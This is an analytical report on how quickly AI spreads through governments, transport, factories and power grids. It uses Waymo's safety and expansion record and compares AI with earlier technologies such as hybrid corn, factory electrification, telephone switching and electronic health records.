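Software companies argued in comments to the White House that the security rules suit products that rarely change. An agency assesses a system at one point in time, and a major change can trigger another assessment. Suppliers often replace AI models, and, as with banks' agents, the old test results may not apply to the new model.

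The government has shortened the first part of this process. A programme called FedRAMP 20x no longer requires a supplier to find a sponsoring agency first. In July 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, said that FedRAMP's average wait had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. The GSA also negotiates prices for the whole government, and in August 2025 it agreed deals that let agencies get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for a year. A shared platform, USAi, lets agencies try several models without buying each one.

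Once a service has authorisation, new models can reach officials quickly. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that FedRAMP had already authorised. However, none of these reforms gives models write access to records such as pension files.

### Trials of chat tools

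The UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial did not compare them with a randomly chosen group without Copilot.

A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade was less encouraging. It covered 1,000 licences over about the same period and used interviews and observed tasks as well as a survey. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster than colleagues without it, but were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

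Both trials took only about three months because they did not change the department's procedures. An official who drafts a letter with Copilot still sends it under the same rules, and the recipient can appeal in the same way. The department can also withdraw the tool at the end of the trial without repairing anyone's records, whereas withdrawing an agent might require such repairs.

This helps explain how generative AI could spread through federal agencies so quickly while so few pilots of other kinds became routine. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while AI uses of all kinds about doubled, from 571 to 1,110. These counts include planned uses.

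### China's targets

China's government is trying to speed up adoption by direct instruction. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan. The plan's targets are more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets cover the whole economy, and the plan gives no formula for measuring them, so a phone with an AI assistant might count towards the 70% as much as an agent that processes a tax file.

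Local governments moved quickly even before the plan. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, many announced that they had installed it. That February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" for tasks such as checking documents and sorting residents' requests. The district claimed large time savings, based on its own figures. The announcements show that Chinese officials can install a model much faster than the usual American process allows, but not how many officials use it or how often it gets a case right.

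Beijing has since become more cautious. In October 2025, two national agencies issued guidelines that describe the models as assistants to officials and tell county governments generally to reuse models from higher levels of government instead of installing their own. That instruction suggests that some of the systems installed in the early rush were duplicates. If so, counting installations would overstate how much China's offices have changed.

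### Agents that work the old software

One proposal is to leave legacy systems in place and have AI agents operate them. Some agents can read a scanned form, open an old program and use it through its screens, as a clerk would, so nobody has to rewrite the program first. Governments already use simpler software of this kind, called robotic process automation, but it follows a fixed script and tends to fail when a screen changes, while an agent can handle more variation.

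At OPM, such an agent could remove some of the copying between systems, but it wouldn't obtain a missing signature or give itself access to a payroll provider's records. It might make auditing harder if the old system recorded every change under one shared account. If the agent misread one digit of a salary, a retiree could receive the wrong pension for years, so staff would need to check a sample of its work.

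The federal deployments that agencies and suppliers have described don't really test the idea, because the agents deal with the public before or around a decision, where a mistake is easier to catch. ExecutiveGov reports that the IRS uses Salesforce's agents to process customer requests, but a Salesforce executive said the agents won't pay out funds or make final decisions. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, agents help collect patients' information at a contact centre. OPM planned to put agents on its phone lines by the end of September 2026, because at peak times its staff can answer fewer than one call in four.

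OPM chose to replace the paper rather than teach an agent to work with it. It expects to digitise the mine's records within a few years, for a fraction of an earlier estimate of up to $200 million. A fair test of using an agent instead would give the same closed pension cases to an agent and to experienced staff, using the old systems, and compare errors as well as time.

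## Cases from transport, factories and power grids

An agent at OPM would work with files and screens that already exist, but before AI can drive a taxi or run a pump, somebody has to buy or refit a machine, and machines last a long time.

Rare situations also matter more in physical work. A car that handles ordinary streets perfectly can still kill someone at an unusual road closure. Engineers can't list every such situation in advance, so they have to run a machine for a very long time as part of showing that it is safe. They have to do some of this at each new site, because cities have different road layouts and factories have different parts, lighting and floors.

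### How long replacement takes

Suppose a type of equipment lasts 20 years and its owners replace a twentieth of it every year. Versions with AI go on sale in year 0, and their share of new purchases rises steadily to 100% in year 10. The installed share after T years is then T²/400 for the first ten years. It grows by five percentage points a year for the next ten years, and after that it is 1 - (30 - T)²/400 until owners replace the last machine without AI in year 30.

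| Year | Share of new purchases with AI | Share of installed equipment with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Sales figures can therefore make AI look far more common than it is. In this example, AI's share of installed equipment reaches 50% ten years after its share of purchases does, a lag of half the equipment's 20-year life. By the same rule, the lag would be two and a half years for machines that last five years and 20 years for machines that last 40.

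Owners can move faster than this schedule by adding AI to equipment they already have. In year 10, three-quarters of the equipment still lacks AI. If a software update could add it to a third of those machines, the installed share would rise from 25% to 50%, five years ahead of schedule. But the update only works on machines that already have suitable sensors, enough computing power and controls that software can operate. Owners may also scrap old equipment early if the savings are large enough.

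A new service can spread without waiting for old equipment to be replaced. A robotaxi company, for example, doesn't need households to replace their cars, and one of its vehicles can carry many people a day.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google research project in 2009. It started charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with an employee behind the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. San Francisco took longer, partly because two state agencies had to approve the service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the vehicles, while the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

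| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| 2026 | over 500,000 |

The first and third figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the others from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Rides grew fivefold in each of the first two intervals, and eWeek suggested they could reach a million a week by early 2026 if that growth continued. In November 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still put them at just over 500,000 a week.

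The current total may be somewhat higher. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses state data to calculate that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up 50% from a year earlier. Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and at least 3,600 in total. These figures imply roughly 24 rides a day for each car in California. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo would provide about 600,000 rides a week, although cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer people.

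Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas, but about 70% of the cars in Bloomberg's estimates were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It is also still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Uber handled about 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, several hundred times as many as Waymo does now.

### What Waymo's safety data cover

If a driverless fleet caused deaths at the human rate of d per mile, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be exp(-dn). That chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/d. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016 with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

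Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from the first million that Waymo (2023) announced in February 2023. This isn't yet enough to prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so fewer miles can give a clear result. Regardless of who was at fault, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the figure of about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo chose the method and calculated the result, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check.

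An independent study supports the general conclusion but found a smaller effect. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US car insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles. It included many crashes without injuries, so its result doesn't contradict Waymo's. It covers only Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for its rivals.

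Waymo has to drive many miles in each new city before it can show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports that over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none.

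The data also leave out some of the hardest driving conditions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, and its cars use only roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A 95% reduction on those streets is weak evidence of how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway.

### What limited each expansion

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping the streets and testing its cars with specialists at the wheel, as it planned to do in Germany (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It then admits passengers gradually. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening the service to the public there (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Expanding an existing service can be much quicker. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles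 in five areas within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Waymo's contract with Uber was part of the constraint in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo relied on Uber to reach customers, so people there can order its cars only through Uber's app until January 2028. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026) relays press reports that Waymo complained about how its cars were cleaned and routed, while Uber complained that the cars suddenly went out of service in bad weather. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

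Freeways have been Waymo's hardest expansion so far. It began carrying passengers on them in California in November 2025, 16 years after the project started. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

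California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Because the cars share software, a fault can shut down a service everywhere at once, just as an update can expand it. Waymo still operates on surface streets, but it must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California's freeways.

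Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore barely affect its safety statistics, however dangerous they were for the workers. Its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in 2026, so test drivers could have covered many miles without encountering the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that federal regulators began investigating Tesla's Cybercab the day after its launch in Austin.

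Another limit is cost. Cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile hadn't changed from the previous quarter. If that rate doesn't fall, Waymo will need more remote help as it expands. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo could continue because it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

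Waymo is the best-documented robotaxi company partly because it survived. In October 2023, a robotaxi from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. This one rare crash, and Cruise's failure to tell regulators promptly about the dragging, hurt the company far more than its average crash rate could have.

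### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks on public roads are several years behind robotaxis. Aurora, a US company, began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the truck. Aurora said this person didn't operate the truck and that its system didn't need anyone in the seat. A self-driving truck company can therefore have a working system and legal permission but still depend on the truck manufacturer's consent.

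Some safety rules also assume that a driver is present. US regulations require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road. In 2024, federal regulators refused to let Aurora use flashing lights instead, but they granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

Driverless trucks have worked in mines for much longer than on ordinary roads. Komatsu put them into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. A mine's owner controls its roads and can keep other people off them, so the trucks meet fewer unexpected situations, and their long record there is weak evidence about when driverless trucks will work on ordinary roads.

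### Industrial robots

The number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a little over 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. That is more than double the number seven years earlier. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* reports that factories installed 603,000 robots during the year, an increase of 11%.

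| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | -19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | -1% |
| Germany | 24,800 | -8% |

Factories worldwide installed about 61,000 more robots than in 2024, and China accounted for almost 60,000 of the increase.

These figures are a poor measure of AI adoption. A conventional robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, sometimes with a camera to correct its position. A newer kind uses a general model, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In principle, such a robot can handle an unfamiliar object without a new program. The IFR's headline figures don't separate the two kinds, but most of the 5 million robots must be conventional because they went into factories before researchers first demonstrated general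 models like these, around 2023.

Even a sudden switch to robots that use learned general models would take years to change most factories. The IFR expects 655,000 robots to be installed in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If every robot installed from the start of 2026 used such a model, and owners kept retiring about 4% of their robots each year, these robots would make up only about 40% of those in use by the end of 2029. The real share will be much lower, because buyers still want conventional robots for jobs that never vary.

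Retrofits could speed this up, since a learned model can in principle control an existing arm. But the factory would have to add cameras and computers and reassess the robot's safety. It would also have less reason to retrofit a robot that already does one job quickly behind a fence than to use the model for a job no robot could do before.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are supposed to avoid some of this refitting because they can use doors, shelves and tools designed for people. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to the IFR's first count, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That is just over 1% of the number of industrial robots installed that year.

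Even fewer of these robots do useful work. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted to collect data to train AI. Carmakers, among the earliest adopters, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

Shipments have risen sharply since then. Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів* reports that Chinese manufacturers shipped over 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and that they hold more than 97% of the world market. The shipment figure may include consumer robots, which the IFR leaves out. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 shipments for the whole of 2026. If the forecast counts the same kinds of robot, manufacturers would have to ship about 70,000 in the second half to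 meet it. Some of the shipped robots may be used only in laboratories.

Two reported uses come closer to real work. Kommersant's *IFR* describes a robot at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, that fits connectors on a production line with over 99% accuracy and has fully replaced manual work on that step. It also reports a claim by the robot maker Figure AI that several of its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator's help. The CATL case is stronger evidence because the robot took over a regular job, whereas Figure AI's claim covers less than nine days. But 99% accuracy would still mean one bad connection in every 100, so the factory's ability to catch errors matters as much as the robot. Both jobs are also repetitive, so they are a limited test of a machine sold mainly on its ability to do many things.

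### Power grids and industrial control

Grids and factories already run on operational technology, the hardware and software that automatically monitors and controls machines, such as the controllers in a substation or a water plant. AI can advise the people who run this equipment, for example by forecasting demand or suggesting a repair. It can also control the equipment directly, by opening a valve or changing a generator's setting. In an intermediate arrangement, AI chooses a setting, but an older controller rejects anything outside fixed limits.

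An AI system's mistakes are harder to undo when it controls equipment than when it only gives advice. Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so a wrong instruction can take effect before anyone notices it. Some protective equipment has to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve the action first. A grid operator that insists on human approval can therefore use AI only for slower decisions.

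The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Britain, Germany and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. It advises operators to:

- check whether they need AI at all or whether an established tool would do;
- keep a person responsible for decisions that affect safety;
- test AI before connecting it to live equipment, and keep a way to run the plant without it;
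- send data out of the control network to the AI where possible, rather than giving the AI a permanent way in.

The agencies say large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They are more comfortable with narrower models that predict, for example, equipment failures. The guidance isn't law, but an operator that ignored it would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

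Documented uses of newer AI mostly involve reading and forecasting. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California began using generative AI in late 2024 to search its technical documents. California's grid operator announced a pilot in 2025 in which AI reads reports about equipment outages. Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to forecast solar power. In all three cases, a person or an older system still decides what the equipment does. This is consistent with the low use of AI in production reported in the Census Bureau's survey.

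Google's data centres are the best example of AI moving from advice to control. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to recommend settings for the centres' cooling systems. By 2018 the AI was changing the settings itself, partly because following its recommendations took operators too much effort. Each site's ordinary control system checked the AI's instructions against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Google owned the buildings and employed the AI's developers, which made adoption easier than it would be for a utility that buys software from a vendor.

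AI does not always have to start with records and forecasts. In early 2022, AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had adjusted these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not control the process. The plant adopted the AI for regular use in 2023. Large batteries are another exception. Tesla's Autobidder software uses forecasts to decide when the Hornsdale battery in South Australia should charge, discharge and sell power. The battery was new, so there were no old procedures to replace, and its own electronics limit what the software can make it do.

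Most of the public examples follow this pattern, but AI has gained control early where its task was narrow and something else could stop a dangerous instruction. Some uses may also be missing from the public record, because operators have security reasons, including the risk of attacks on infrastructure, not to describe what controls their equipment.

Long-lived equipment delays AI that controls machinery more than AI that only gives advice. A utility can buy a forecasting service without changing its substations, but an old controller may have no safe way to accept instructions from AI. Large transformers can last 40 years, which would imply a 20-year lag in the replacement example. But utilities can replace controllers sooner than transformers, so a grid could be ready for AI long before most of its heavy equipment has been replaced.

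## How long earlier technologies took

Earlier technologies took from less than a year to more than a century to spread. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things. Some follow farms or firms in one country until most have adopted a technology, while others estimate when it first reached each country. The studies of farms and firms are the better guide to how soon hospitals, banks or utilities might use AI agents.

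### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing genetically different lines of corn, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to its share of the corn land in each state and in smaller farming districts. According to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021), the data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curves fitted well in all of them. Griliches set each district's ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, by hand. That was safer than guessing the ceiling for AI agents, because farmers in the main corn-growing states had already switched almost completely.

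Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, described the spread of hybrid corn in each area as a curve with a start date, a rate and a ceiling, and explained the differences between areas mostly by profit. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn land by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Southern farmers had little choice about the delay, because a hybrid bred for one area's growing season often did badly in another. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area, and seed companies went first to where they expected the largest profits. Public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started work early, which helped hybrids spread north faster than south.

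Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid seed, their rate of adoption depended on how much they stood to gain. On Griliches's scale, a rate of 1 means that hybrids go from 12% to 88% of corn land in four years, and a rate of 0.5 means eight years. Rates were highest around Iowa, where the land was good. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only four to an acre that yields 20. Profit also affected how much land hybrids eventually covered. They reached nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota. Griliches conceded that poor land and poor farmers tend to occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

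Hybrid corn seed had to be bred for each area, much as an agent has to be connected and tested at each hospital. But a farmer could try the corn cheaply on a small plot and see the results by the next harvest. Almost nobody in Iowa planted all their land with it the first time. It also needed no new buildings or procedures, so it is an example of how fast a technology can spread when little else has to change.

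### New machines in industry

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. All but one required heavy new equipment. Stokey reports that an innovation took 7.8 years on average to reach half of the large firms in an industry, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years.

Mansfield then tried to explain why the rates differed. In his equation, the rate r equals a constant for the industry plus 0.53 × π, minus a term for the size of the investment, where π is the payback period that firms normally demanded divided by the innovation's own payback period. An innovation that pays for itself in half the usual time has π = 2. In one of the industries, the constant is -0.57. Leaving out the investment term, π = 2 then gives r = 0.49, and the rise from 10% to 90% of firms takes nine years. With π = 1.5, it takes more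 than 19 years. A fairly small difference in profitability can therefore double the time an innovation takes to spread.

The equation fits almost perfectly, but its six numbers were estimated from just twelve innovations, one of which strongly influences the result. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially since Griliches found much the same effect on farms.

A firm that has adopted a machine may also take years to use it throughout its operations. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, describes Mansfield's later study of 30 railways that were changing to diesel locomotives. More than 70% of them took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took more than 14 years. This delay adds to the time a machine takes to spread from firm to firm. If half the firms in an industry have adopted a machine, and each uses it for half its work,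 the machine does about a quarter of the industry's work.

A falling price doesn't always start rapid adoption, because adoption can also depend on the cost of the old method. Tractors were on sale in the US by 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought them. In research described by Stokey, Manuelli and Seshadri attribute much of the delay to farm wages, which stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply. Tractors mainly save labour, so they became more worthwhile as wages rose.

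### When technologies reached each country

The longest lags in this literature come from comparisons between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data from 166 countries over two centuries.

Few countries recorded the first use of a telephone or a steamship, so the researchers inferred the date from how the amount in use grew later. A simplified version of the equation is:

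y = a + b × t + c × ln(t - τ - D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, adjusted for the country's income, t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the number of years the technology took to arrive. The amount in use grows at a rate of b + c/(t - τ - D), which is high just after arrival and then declines. If c = 1, for example, the second term adds 50 percentage points to annual growth two years after arrival and two points after 50 years. A country where growth is still slowing quickly must therefore have started recently. The constant a measures depth, which is how much of the technology a country uses in the long run compared with others.

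Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They kept only the estimates that were plausible and reasonably precise, about 65% of the total.

| Technology | Invention year used | Average years to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
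| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Both averages measure the time until a country starts to use a technology, not until most of its hospitals do, so they don't forecast how fast institutions will adopt AI. By this measure, AI has already arrived almost everywhere. Most of the countries in the samples are also outside the rich West. An average over all technologies also hides large differences between them. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries accounted for 18%.

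The results on depth of use are more relevant. Comin and Mestieri found that the average country eventually used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Outside the West, this figure was about 0.5% lower for each year later a technology was invented. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* reports that countries that used one technology less tended to use others less too. That suggests the obstacles often come from the country's own characteristics, such as its skills or institutions, and remain when a new technology arrives.

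### Electric motors in factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow industrial change. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929.

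A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a single large electric motor and kept the shafts in place. This saved some fuel but changed little else, since the machines still had to stand close to a shaft and the whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

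The larger gains came when each machine had its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Engineers had to learn how to design these new factories, and an owner whose old building and steam engine still worked had good reason to wait. Growing industries that were already building new plants tended to switch earlier.

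Power stations also became larger and their prices fell during those decades, so some of the delay was a sensible wait for cheaper electricity rather than slowness to see the benefits. Adoption dates and shares alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed to the delay.

### Telephone switching at AT&T

In the early twentieth century, most American telephone calls went through an operator, who plugged a cord into a switchboard to connect two lines. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and the next year an independent telephone company opened an exchange that used one. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, began to automate only in the late 1910s. By 1940 it had replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half its network. The last manual exchange in its system closed in 1978.

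AT&T had few of the problems that delay AI in a hospital. It made its own equipment instead of relying on outside vendors, and it employed some of the best engineers in the country. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay in automating switching to the operators' connections with the rest of the business. Besides connecting calls, operators took part in billing, answered customers' questions and dealt with faults. Automatic switching also required telephones with dials, new numbers and directories, and a way for automatic exchanges to handle calls from manual ones. AT&T had to redesign all of this before automatic switches could replace operators.

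Automation also depended on the size of the market. In a city with many exchanges, an operator often had to pass a call to another operator, so the work became more complicated as the network grew. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation was profitable in larger markets first and spread to smaller ones as the equipment improved or demand increased. Some of the later delay probably made business sense, because a small town's exchange might not have saved enough in wages to pay for the machine.

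Connecting a telephone call was simple and repetitive, and machines could do it in the 1890s. But as in radiology, a machine that did one task well couldn't replace the operator's whole job.

### Electronic health records

American researchers were building electronic patient records by the early 1970s. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, called for them to become standard within a decade. But in 2008 only about 9% of US hospitals had even a basic system, one that could hold information such as doctors' notes, medication lists and test results.

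The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money from 2011 if they used certified electronic health record systems in specified ways, and it cut Medicare payments from 2015 for those that didn't. The programme cost more than $30 billion. By 2015, 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

The evidence that the subsidy caused much of this is unusually good. Some hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, weren't eligible for the money. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) found that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference suggests that the programme added about eight points a year, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

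The benefits are harder to show. In 2005, researchers at RAND estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $80 billion a year, in a study partly paid for by companies that sold records systems. Two RAND researchers wrote in 2013 that the promised savings had not appeared, partly because hospitals' systems were hard to use and didn't exchange data easily. A 2016 study observed 57 doctors and found that they spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. It did not compare them with doctors who used paper, so it can't show how much of that time the software added, but it does show that a hospital can adopt the software without freeing its doctors from paperwork.

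Hospitals, too, were slower to adopt advanced functions than to install the basic systems. In 2015 only about two in five had most of the more advanced functions, such as those that use the records to measure the hospital's own performance. The law had paid hospitals mainly to install systems and meet a list of requirements, so they focused on that work.

### Television

Television is a useful contrast to the institutional cases because households chose it for themselves. About 9% of American homes had a set in 1950, 65% in 1955 and 87% in 1960. The table compares television's spread with two of the institutional cases, using the logistic formula and assuming a ceiling of 100%.

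| Technology in the US | Earlier share | Later share | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (share of power driving factory machinery) | 5% in 1899 | 78% in 1929 | about 31 years |
| Television (share of homes) | 9% in 1950 | 87% in 1960 | about 10 years |
| Electronic health records (share of hospitals) | 9% in 2008 | 84% in 2015 | about 8 years |

The figure for motors measures their share of power, so it reflects how heavily factories used them as well as how many had them. Adoption would look somewhat faster if the row counted any factory with a motor. Even so, once the government was paying, electronic records spread among hospitals at least as fast as televisions spread among households, so institutions can evidently adopt technology quickly. Hospitals took so long because they lacked a strong reason to adopt the records earlier.

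A family that wanted a television needed little except money and a nearby station. More than nine in ten homes already had electricity, the set fitted into the living room, and nobody had to approve the purchase or learn a new job. The family that paid for the set also benefited from it, and advertisers paid for the programmes.

How long television took to spread depends on the starting date. Philo Farnsworth transmitted an electronic picture in 1927, and American stations got their first commercial licences in 1941. Television took about 27 years from 1927 to reach half of American homes. Most of that time was due to engineering work, a world war and a lack of stations, rather than households hesitating to buy sets.

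### Conditions that recur

The clearest difference between the slow cases and the fast ones is that the slow ones required redesign. Factories had to change their layout and AT&T had to change its phones and billing, while a household didn't have to rearrange its living room. The early factories with one big motor resemble an office that uses a chatbot to draft letters under its old procedures. Those factories got a small gain at low cost, but their owners learned little from it about the larger gain from rebuilding.

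Dependence on other users has a similar effect, but someone other than the adopter has to act. AT&T could redesign its own network, but a hospital can't make a neighbouring hospital's records compatible with its own, and the US pension office can't open a payroll provider's system to an AI agent. A standard or a law may be the only solution, because no single adopter gets enough of the benefit to pay for the change.

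The evidence that long-lived equipment causes delay comes mainly from cases like the steam-powered factories. Mansfield tested, using twelve innovations, whether those that made durable equipment obsolete spread more slowly. Stokey reports that the effect went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so small a sample. Old software may be a weaker obstacle than old machinery if an agent can use it instead of replacing it.

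The split between who paid and who benefited mattered most for electronic health records. Hospitals paid for the software, while insurers and patients received some of the savings from fewer repeated tests. That split doesn't explain every delay. Factory owners both paid for electric motors and kept the profits, but the switch still took about 30 years.

Of these conditions, subsidies have the strongest evidence, because hospitals that were ineligible for them provide a comparison. A subsidy for AI agents in hospitals or government offices could therefore raise adoption quickly, but if it rewards installation, it might mostly produce installations. Public money can also pay for the work that makes a technology usable, such as the work that research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did on corn. For agents, the equivalent might be shared tests or standard connections to patient records.

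### How far the comparison with AI holds

Histories of technology leave out most failures. AT&T began selling a video telephone service, the Picturephone, in 1970 and gave up on it within a few years, so it left no long diffusion curve. All twelve innovations that Mansfield studied eventually reached every large firm. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies from a database of 104 because those had enough data for both rich and poor countries, then assumed they represented all technologies. Averages from such samples probably overstate a new technology's chance of success. This bias matters less for chatbots, which are already in wide use, than for agents in hospitals.

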